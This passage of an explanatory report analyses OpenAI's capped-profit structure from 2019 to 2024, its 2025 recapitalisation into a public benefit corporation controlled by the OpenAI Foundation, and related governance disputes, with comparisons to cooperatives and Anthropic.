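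The Law Commission correctly notes that outside investors could not force a conversion on their own, since each would have one vote and users would normally outnumber them. But users can also vote to convert. Millions of building society members did so, and giving every member an equal vote did not prevent it.

Co-operatives UK's *Law Commission* reports that many of the proposals match what the sector wants, but a few raised concerns. In October 2025 the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby (2025), in *Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies*, linked the review to the government's promise to double the size of the cooperative and mutual sector.

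The Law Commission has already completed a companion review, announced in *Friendly societies to benefit from simpler, modernised rules*. Its final report and draft bill on cooperatives will not appear until early 2027, which a message reproduced in Co-operatives and Mutuals Wales' *The Law Commission update on their review* attributes to "internal resourcing and scheduling". The government will then decide whether to put the bill before Parliament.

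## OpenAI from 2019 to 2024: how the capped-profit partnership worked

OpenAI wrote its own profit cap into contracts with its investors, whereas a cooperative or a housing association registers under a law that already sets some of its limits. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donors, including Elon Musk, who gave about $38m. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ensure that everyone benefits. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

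Rivals such as Google ran their own data centres, and skilled staff were expensive. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9m in 2016 (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). Announcing the partnership in March 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. TechCrunch quoted Sutskever as saying that OpenAI could not stay at the forefront of research without "massively increasing our compute investment".

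### The terms of 2019

The nonprofit controlled the new partnership, which employed around 100 people. Each investor negotiated a cap on returns, and the nonprofit owned any returns above it. The caps in the first round were 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected them to be lower in later rounds.

Investors had no guarantee of reaching their cap. They and the employees agreed in writing that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only directors without a stake could vote on some decisions, including payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

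OpenAI hoped the arrangement would last until its mission was complete, but it reserved the right to "update our implementation". It said it was committed "legally and personally" only to the mission.

The multiples did fall. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the cap was by then in single digits. Microsoft had invested $1bn in July 2019, outside the first round, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was.

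### Who would receive the profits first

OpenAI did not publish the order in which it would pay its partners. Journalists saw documents about it in January 2023, when Microsoft was about to invest another $10bn. More details emerged in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which he accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose.

*Inside the structure of OpenAI's looming new investment from Microsoft and VCs* (Fortune, 2023) describes documents under which "first close partners" would recover their original investment before anyone else received a profit. Microsoft would then receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13bn. Fortune could not tell whether the first close partners were the first-round investors, such as Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation, or later ones.

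After that, according to Kahn's *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up* (2023), Microsoft would receive 49% until it had made $92bn, and its shares would then pass to the nonprofit. The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) cites a report by the news site Semafor that other investors would hold another 49% and the nonprofit 2%. The documents put the ceiling for venture investors at $150bn. Once OpenAI had paid its investors and employees in full, the nonprofit would control all further profit. A separate report in Fortune (2023), based on a person familiar with the deal, also gave Microsoft's share as nearly half but did not mention a first stage at 75%.

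At the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the figures in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92bn, according to GeekWire. Kahn had added the $13bn investment to get $105bn, but the court accounts treat $92bn as the overall return. If $92bn is the overall return, Microsoft's caps averaged about seven times its investment, which fits Altman's remark.

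David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI would have to make $275bn before it had met every capped claim (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The nonprofit had a capped claim for $6.08bn, based on intellectual property that the agreement valued at $60.8m. Anything above $275bn would also belong to the nonprofit.

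| Term | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cap for the first round | 100 times the investment | Official |
| Microsoft's share of profits | 75%, then 49% | Reported |
| Microsoft's ceiling | $92bn | Reported in 2023, testified in 2026 |
| Venture investors' ceiling | $150bn | Reported |
| All capped claims together | $275bn | Testified by Musk's expert |
| The nonprofit's own capped claim | $6.08bn | Testified by Musk's expert |
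| Profit above all the caps | Goes to the nonprofit | Official |

The figures are at least compatible. Microsoft, the venture investors and the nonprofit account for about $248bn of the $275bn, which leaves $27bn for employees and early investors. If the first round raised a little over $100m, returns at its cap of 100 times would take up more than $10bn of that.

### When the nonprofit would have been paid

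If the caps stay fixed and the first repayment to early partners is too small to matter, Microsoft receives 75% of profits until it has $13bn, then 49% until it has $92bn in all. Other investors and employees receive the remaining 25% at first, then share profits with Microsoft and the nonprofit in the proportions Semafor reported, up to a combined limit of $177bn.

| Total profit paid out | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | Nonprofit | Nonprofit's share |
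|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $53.5bn | $44.8bn | $1.7bn | 1.7% |
| $300bn | $92.0bn | $176.9bn | $31.1bn | 10% |
| $1,000bn | $92.0bn | $176.9bn | $731.1bn | 73% |

Microsoft would have reached its cap when total profits were about $179bn, and the others would have reached theirs at $275bn. Kahn pointed out in 2023 that Apple earned only about $100bn a year, so OpenAI would have had to earn almost three years' worth of Apple's profits before the nonprofit received a large sum. The nonprofit was therefore entitled to very little of the profits if OpenAI was merely successful, and to most of them if it was extraordinarily successful.

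Schizer objected that the nonprofit would get only about 2.2% of the first $275bn, and asked whether Microsoft's contribution was 15 times as important. But the nonprofit had better terms relative to what it contributed. Its claim was exactly 100 times its contribution, the same multiple as in the first round, while Microsoft contributed over 200 times as much as the nonprofit for a claim 15 times as large.

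That answer depends on whether the nonprofit's intellectual property was really worth $60.8m, only 1.6 times what Musk alone had donated. If it was worth $600m, the same multiple would have given the nonprofit $60bn. Low valuations of American health insurers caused a similar problem in the 1980s.

### Caps that grow by 20% a year

In January 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI planned to let investors' maximum payouts rise by 20% a year, as The Decoder noted at the time. The increases were to begin in 2025. After n increases, a cap that starts at C becomes

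C × 1.2ⁿ.

It doubles in about 3.8 years. A cap of 100 times passes 600 times in ten years, when it reaches 619.

OpenAI did not announce this change. The best confirmation comes from Microsoft, in a memo that Nadella discussed in court, which had a footnote about the 20% increase. Luciano-Adams adds that Microsoft's cap would also rise with inflation. Schizer described the increases as applying to investors in general, but there is less evidence for investors other than Microsoft.

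A reasonable argument for raising the cap somewhat is that a fixed multiple gives a lower annual return the longer an investor waits. Seven times the investment amounts to about 21% a year over ten years but only 10% a year over twenty. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it hoped to work out how to produce a return only after creating safe AGI, so investors could expect a long wait.

But 20% a year is more than most investors need as compensation for waiting. If an investor could earn 15% elsewhere, Microsoft's $92bn cap would have a present value of about $141bn if OpenAI paid it after ten increases. An investment that grows by 20% a year or less can never catch up with a cap that rises by 20% a year.

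Raising the investors' caps leaves less for the nonprofit. If OpenAI paid out $1tn at once, the nonprofit would receive $731bn before any increase. If all the investors' caps rose, it would receive $442bn after four increases and nothing after ten, when the caps would total almost $1.7tn.

Kahn tested a forecast he called hugely optimistic, in which OpenAI earned $350m in 2024 and doubled its profit every year, and he estimated that paying off Microsoft would still take a decade. On the same forecast, if the caps were fixed, the nonprofit would have to wait until 2033, when total profits would pass $275bn, and investors would collect $269bn. If the unpaid part of every investor's cap grew by 20% a year from 2025, the nonprofit would have to wait until 2036, and investors would collect about $1.7tn. No company has come close to the profits this forecast requires in its last years, but growing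 caps would also delay the nonprofit's share under more modest forecasts, because a young company earns most of its profit late and the caps grow in the meantime.

### The dispute over 100 times

Critics in 2019 thought the first-round cap was too high to matter. TechCrunch calculated that a $10m investment would have to generate $1bn before the cap took effect, and reported concern that the structure was "limited" in name only. It also asked how OpenAI, which had once wanted to be free of the need for financial returns, now differed from the corporations it had set itself against.

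OpenAI replied that AGI would be worth many times the cap, and that most of the value would therefore still go to humanity. Its announcement said the company expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees.

The two sides disagreed mostly about how large OpenAI's profits might become. If it became a prosperous software company, the critics were right that investors would receive nearly everything. If it earned trillions, capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment would leave most of the money to the nonprofit. But a lower cap would have left the nonprofit more in both cases, so to defend the higher one OpenAI still had to show that investors would have refused a cap of 20 times.

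The critics underestimated how soon the cap might matter. By May 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852bn. At that price, anyone who had invested when the company was worth less than about $8.5bn would have made more than 100 times their money on paper, ignoring dilution. If later share issues had cut an investor's stake to a third of its original size, the threshold would be about $2.8bn.

Investors may also have influenced OpenAI's research while their returns were still far below the caps. Former employees told Kahn that Microsoft's 2019 investment pushed the company towards commercial products and helped focus it on large language models at the expense of other research. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI might have chosen the same path without Microsoft because the models worked so well.

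### Why it was weaker than an asset lock

Returns above OpenAI's caps belonged to a charity, much as they would under an asset lock, but no statute fixed the caps, so the parties to the contracts could renegotiate them in private. The public learned from a press report that the caps would rise, and the memo came out in court three years later. Britain's regulator, by contrast, held public consultations before loosening the dividend cap.

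Microsoft's profit rights were harder to change. Its claim on future profits made newer investors' shares less valuable, and in 2024 some of those investors hoped it would give up part of that claim. The Information reported, however, that Microsoft could veto any change. The nonprofit relied on its directors to protect its claim to profits above the caps.

Those directors changed after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates for the new board because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested a candidate who later joined. According to GeekWire, he said Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and the board could have ignored his advice. Even so, Microsoft, the investor with the largest known capped claim, had some influence over who would protect the nonprofit's share.

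The cap also covered only returns on the investment. Unlike an asset lock, it set no minimum price for a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and wider rights in 2023. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, said the company had collected roughly $9.5bn in revenue through the relationship, according to Quartz (2026).

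This does not prove that Microsoft paid too little. Kahn could not establish in 2023 whether Microsoft owed royalties, and The Decoder noted that nobody outside knew whether OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's cloud would count towards repaying the investment. But an investor that is also a supplier and a licensee can profit in ways that a cap on its shares does not limit, as Tottenham's holding company could.

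### How much OpenAI raised under the cap

Microsoft committed $1bn in 2019, $2bn in 2021 and $10bn in 2023. Including its first round of over $100m, OpenAI had raised at least $13.1bn under the cap by mid-2024, more than five times what the farm cooperative CHS raised from its preferred shares. Unlike CHS, OpenAI had no steady profits, and it expected to lose more than $500m in 2022. A risky company can therefore raise large sums with capped shares.

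The narrower claim, that ordinary investors are reluctant to provide such sums, is better supported. According to GeekWire, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that he had learned of a $500m round that OpenAI was raising with its new capped structure, which he called "surprising and interesting". If this was the round that raised just over $100m, OpenAI was well short of its target until Microsoft invested. Nadella testified that other potential investors had declined. The cap may have put them off, but they would have worried even without it, because OpenAI had no products and no plan to sell any soon.

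Unlike a venture fund, Microsoft wanted more than a return on its shares, as do the cities and employers that own Austrian housing associations. It wanted OpenAI as a customer for its cloud business, and it wanted technology that it could put into its own products. Kahn estimated that if OpenAI's technology helped Microsoft raise its share of the search market from 3% to 10%, the extra revenue alone would probably cover the $10bn. Much of the investment was computing power rather than cash.

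Some venture funds accepted the cap even though OpenAI was losing money. In early 2023 they were offering to buy shares from its employees while Microsoft negotiated its own deal, which valued the company at about $29bn. The funds' money went to the employees rather than to OpenAI. Fortune noted that the funds might not have to wait for OpenAI's profits, because they could sell the shares to other investors.

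## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026: why the cap was removed and what replaced it

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6bn at a valuation of $157bn. Press reports said the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a conventional for-profit company within two years. OpenAI restructured a year before that reported deadline, and by the end of October 2025 its investors held ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit had exchanged its right to all profit above the caps for about 26% of the company, but it still appointed the board, a power that OpenAI had at first planned to take away.

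### Money with conditions

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and use them to fund charitable work in fields such as health and education. It would lose both control of the business and its claim on profits above the caps.

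In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a much larger round, of up to $40bn at a valuation of $300bn. If OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, the total would shrink to $20bn. A delay could therefore cost OpenAI $20bn, three times what it had raised in the October 2024 round.

*Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, from the newsletter Obsolete, says investors could reportedly claw back $26.6bn plus interest. That looks like the $6.6bn from 2024 added to $20bn from the SoftBank round. But the terms SoftBank described let it decline to pay the $20bn, not demand it back, so the amount OpenAI might have had to repay was probably closer to $6.6bn.

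OpenAI confirmed in general terms that such conditions existed. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of the company's structure, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". They also listed rivals' fundraising and spending plans: Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12bn, Meta planned to spend up to $65bn that year, and Google planned to spend $75bn.

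This is the best available evidence that the cap put investors off, but the lawyers named no investor, and they blamed the whole structure, which did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". They were also writing for a client that wanted approval to change that structure. Their claim that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost billions of dollars to develop is hard to believe, because OpenAI had by then raised little more than $1.1bn from investors.

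### Why the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities. For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, a week after the funding round closed. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and coordinated with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

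In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4bn for the nonprofit, or 62% of investors' valuation of the entire company four months earlier. OpenAI dismissed the offer as a sham by a competitor who wanted to disrupt its fundraising. If that is right, the price is poor evidence of what the nonprofit's rights were worth.

Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general, raised a more principled objection in April. Fortune counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI. OpenAI's main argument for the plan was that it needed capital to keep up with its rivals. On the signatories' reading, a charity that gave up control to keep up might help build AGI and still fail in its mission.

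The signatories also rejected the standard defence of conversions, that a charity loses nothing if it receives a fair price. According to Obsolete's summary, they believed no sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI. A foundation with $100bn could pay for a great deal of medical research, but it could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous system. OpenAI's reply in the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* did not answer the point about control. The company said that any changes would help the broader public benefit from AI, and that other AI laboratories were also public benefit corporations.

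On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would still remove the profit caps, but that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It attributed the decision on control to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and Delaware Department of Justice officials say it followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

According to Obsolete, the investors' reported conditions had concerned the nonprofit's control, yet they accepted this compromise, which preserved that control and removed the caps. SoftBank paid the rest of its commitment in December 2025. Investors seem to have cared more about the limit on their returns than about who appointed the directors, although they may simply have doubted that the nonprofit would ever use its power against them.

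### One dominant company or many

Altman gave a different reason for dropping the caps. In a letter to employees, he wrote that the old structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did in a world with many great AGI companies.

The argument has some logic. If one company controlled AGI, it could charge whatever customers would bear and might earn many trillions of dollars in profit. A cap would then be the main way for everyone else to share in that profit. If several companies compete, they push prices down, and customers receive much of the benefit without a cap. The nonprofit's claim on enormous profits would then be worth less, so it would lose less by giving the claim up.

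Obsolete objected that if OpenAI was no longer likely to make trillions, investors would not expect to reach the caps and so had no reason to press for their removal.

Both sides overlooked how low the caps had become relative to OpenAI's value. Microsoft's cap averaged about seven times its investment. Musk's expert witness put all the capped claims together at $275bn, and by October 2025 investors valued the company at about $500bn. Returns could exceed the caps if OpenAI became just one of several very large technology companies. Investors therefore had good reason to want the caps gone even if they agreed with Altman about competition. But his argument is no reason for the nonprofit to give up its claim to returns above the caps, which had become much more likely to pay out.

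### The terms of the recapitalisation

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. Taylor (2025), the chair of its board, valued the nonprofit's new stake at about $130bn in *Built to benefit everyone*.

 The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received three things.

| | What it gives the Foundation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | About 26% of the company, with no cap |
| A warrant | More shares, of an undisclosed number, if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
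| Class N shares | The sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them |

Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth some $135bn, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250bn of cloud services from Microsoft in return for its cooperation.

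The Class N shares are separate from the 26% stake. Bracy and her co-author, who campaign against the restructuring, point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. This separation protects the Foundation's control from dilution when OpenAI issues new shares. It also means that control no longer depends on the Foundation having any financial interest in the company.

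The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists what OpenAI promised in exchange for the state agreeing not to object. The Foundation must approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company and any new shares that carry a vote on directors. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of an AI model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

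These promises protect the nonprofit's control much better than its financial interests. Neither state required any limit on investors' returns. Jennings insisted on fair financial treatment for the nonprofit, but Bonta's agreement relies on information from OpenAI, including its assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable. Neither the Delaware statement nor the California memorandum includes a valuation.

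The Foundation's board can also choose to give up its Class N shares. OpenAI must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a reduction in its rights, but the memorandum does not require his approval. He would have to rely on his general powers over charities to stop either one. In Austria, by contrast, a sale of shares in a housing association needs the regional government's consent.

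### Comparing the old claim with the new stake

The nonprofit exchanged a claim on everything above the caps for a fixed share of the whole. Let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for all its owners, C the sum of the capped claims, and s the nonprofit's new stake. The old right pays V − C once V exceeds C, and nothing before that. The new stake pays sV. The old right is therefore worth more if

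V − C > sV, or V > C/(1 − s).

If capped claims total $275bn, the nonprofit's old right to all value above them is worth more than its 26% stake once OpenAI's total value passes about $372bn. If the capped claims had grown to $1tn, the threshold would be about $1.35tn.

| Total value | Old right, C = $275bn | Old right, C = $1tn | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300bn | $25bn | nil | $78bn |
| $500bn | $225bn | nil | $130bn |
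| $1,000bn | $725bn | nil | $260bn |
| $3,000bn | $2,725bn | $2,000bn | $780bn |

At the $500bn valuation of October 2025, the nonprofit either gave up $95bn or gained $130bn, depending on C, the total of the capped claims. But a valuation is an average over many possible outcomes, and the nonprofit's old right to any value above C is worth more when some of those outcomes are very high. If OpenAI has an even chance of being worth $300bn or $700bn, the average is $500bn and, with capped claims of $1tn, the old right is worthless. If it instead has a 90% chance of being worth $200bn and a 10% chance of being worth $3.2tn, the average is still $500bn, but the old right is worth $220bn, compared with $130bn for the stake that replaced it.

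Altman's argument about competition implies that a $3.2tn outcome is unlikely. But less than a year after the exchange, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4tn, slightly above the higher of the two thresholds.

The formula also doesn't account for the timing of payments. If OpenAI paid out $50bn a year for twenty years, the old right with C at $275bn would bring the nonprofit $725bn and the stake would bring it $260bn. But under the old right the capped investors would be paid first, so the nonprofit would receive nothing for the first five years. At a discount rate of 10%, valued a year before the first payment, the old right is worth $222bn and the stake $111bn. At 20%, the gap is smaller, with the old right worth $86bn and the stake $63bn.

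Other omissions work in different directions:

- **Dilution.** OpenAI raised about $122bn in early 2026 at a valuation of $852bn, including the new money. If the Foundation bought none of the shares, its 26% would have fallen to about 22%. Under the old structure, new investors would probably have added to the capped claims instead.
- **The warrant.** It makes the new package worth more than 26%, especially if OpenAI's share price rises enormously.
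- **The escalator.** The reported increases of 20% a year would have raised C, and the threshold with it.
- **The nonprofit's own capped claim.** This was worth up to $6.08bn and counts towards the $275bn. Including it lowers the first threshold to about $363bn.

A reasonable adviser could therefore have concluded either that the nonprofit gained from the exchange or that it lost. The answer depends mainly on how fast the caps would have grown and how likely OpenAI was to become one of the most valuable companies in history.

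### What the Foundation has done with its stake

The Foundation can use the new shares now, which is a clear advantage over the old claim. Taylor described them as a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, the nonprofit had very little to spend. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51m in 2018 to $3.3m in 2019, when the capped partnership took over the business. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6m.

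The Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167bn at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of this, $140.2bn was equity and $26.8bn was rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The New York Times reported that this made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, as cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

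If the Foundation's equity was still 26% of OpenAI, the warrant raised its total interest to about 31% of the company's value. The old right, with capped claims of $275bn, would be worth more than a 31% interest only if OpenAI were worth more than about $398bn.

The Foundation gave away about $41m in 2025. In March 2026 it promised to give at least $1bn over the following year, or 0.6% of its $167bn endowment. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists health, AI safety, jobs and community programmes among the Foundation's priorities. The Foundation has also committed $25bn to health and AI resilience, without a timetable. A larger endowment helps the public only when the Foundation spends it. Most of the money is still in OpenAI shares, so the Foundation's budget depends on the success of the company it is supposed to restrain.

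### Disputes over control

After the May 2025 announcement, the group Not for Private Gain complained that the new plan still removed the caps and did not, by default, put the charitable purpose ahead of profit. After the attorneys general had finished their reviews, its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. The group counted 20 concessions and considered the rule on safety decisions the most important, but it still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

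The mission now takes priority in fewer decisions than it did. Investors in the capped partnership had agreed that OpenAI's duty to its mission came before profit. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the public benefit, the interests of people the company affects, and those of shareholders. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first only in decisions about safety and security. That rule covers decisions about delaying a risky model, but probably not decisions about keeping a free version of ChatGPT. Bracy notes that the company's articles do not define safety and security decisions.

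In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying it had never imposed its values on the business. This is slightly too strong, since the board dismissed Altman in 2023, though it took him back after nearly all the staff backed him. A group of charities and unions told California's attorney general that the employees were protecting their own stakes in the company. OpenAI replied that there was "zero support" for this. Whatever the employees' motives, the episode suggests that a board's legal power to dismiss the chief executive is of limited use if the staff can leave.

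Overlapping boards make conflict between the Foundation and the company even less likely. When OpenAI announced the plan in May 2025, Taylor said the same people would initially sit on both boards. The attorneys general required that, within a year of the recapitalisation, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, hold no seat on the company's board.

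Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. California had earlier refused him permission to sue on the state's behalf. These two decisions leave enforcement largely to the attorneys general. Bracy reported in July 2026 that the California attorney general's office had confirmed a continuing investigation into OpenAI.

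### Raising money without the cap

The large round of early 2026 fits OpenAI's claim that investors wanted ordinary shares. The next round went less well. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI was seeking $30bn at a valuation of $1.4tn. In October the valuation fell to $1.25tn, and OpenAI then cut its target to $20bn. It had secured $11bn and hoped an offering to wealthy individuals would help make up the difference.

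The reports attribute the shortfall to market conditions. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) relays the Financial Times' account that some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that OpenAI had extended the round by early December. The shortfall shows that a company can have trouble raising capital for reasons unrelated to a profit cap. Removing the cap may still have helped, since a capped OpenAI might have raised even less.

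OpenAI now plans to sell shares to the public. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected it to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Bracy's coalition has asked the American securities regulator to make OpenAI disclose the risks of investing in a company under a charity's control. A listing would make a new cap very hard to impose, because thousands of shareholders would have paid a price that assumed unlimited returns.

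### Anthropic, which never had a cap

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, is also a public benefit corporation but has never capped its investors' returns. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3bn from the listing and another $26bn from a private share sale. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5tn, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

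Anthropic also set shares aside for public benefit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) discusses who decides what the resulting fund gives away. The value of such a fund rises in proportion to the share price, as does the value of the OpenAI Foundation's ordinary shares. Neither arrangement has the main attraction of OpenAI's cap, which would have given the public a growing proportion of the company's value if profits became enormous.

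Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission, can appoint four of its seven directors. All seven co-founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore join forces against it in a dispute about safety. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20bn and employees hold an estimated $232bn, so delaying a profitable model could cost them a great deal. OpenAI's shareholders have no equivalent power over the Class N shares, so its nonprofit's control is more secure on paper.

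OpenAI and Anthropic were both raising money without profit caps in the same weeks of autumn 2026, and only Anthropic raised the full amount it sought. Anthropic's success supports OpenAI's argument that a capped company would have faced strong competition for investors. It doesn't show whether investors would have refused to fund OpenAI with a cap, because OpenAI didn't offer them that option.

### How far each explanation fits

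The need for risk capital explains the timing well. OpenAI was losing money and wanted far larger sums than before. Investors made their money conditional on a new structure and paid once it was in place. But their demands do not fully explain why OpenAI removed the caps on existing investments, because it could in principle have kept those caps and sold uncapped shares to new investors. Britain made a similar distinction in 2010, when it raised the dividend cap for community interest companies only on new shares.

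Microsoft could reportedly veto the restructuring, which gave it the bargaining power to ask for better terms. Its returns were originally capped at $92bn, or about $110bn after one increase of 20%. Its new stake was worth $135bn on the first day and could keep rising. Microsoft gave up some commercial rights but still made a large gain on money it had already invested, as the self-interest explanation would predict.

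The evidence of self-interest among OpenAI's directors is weaker. Most of them were independent, and Altman received no shares in the recapitalisation. The nonprofit also received far more than American health insurers paid when they converted in the 1980s, and two attorneys general reviewed the deal. But employees gained when their caps were removed, and the board had known since 2023 how much influence employees had. Without the advisers' valuation, outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit received a fair price.

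OpenAI also lacked the two protections that have preserved Austria's limits, steady rents to borrow against and a statute fixing the cap. The attorneys general had enough power to preserve the nonprofit's control, which OpenAI had intended to end, so they might also have been able to preserve some form of cap. They concentrated on safety, control and a fair price, and accepted that the nonprofit would receive shares in place of its claim to the profits above the caps.
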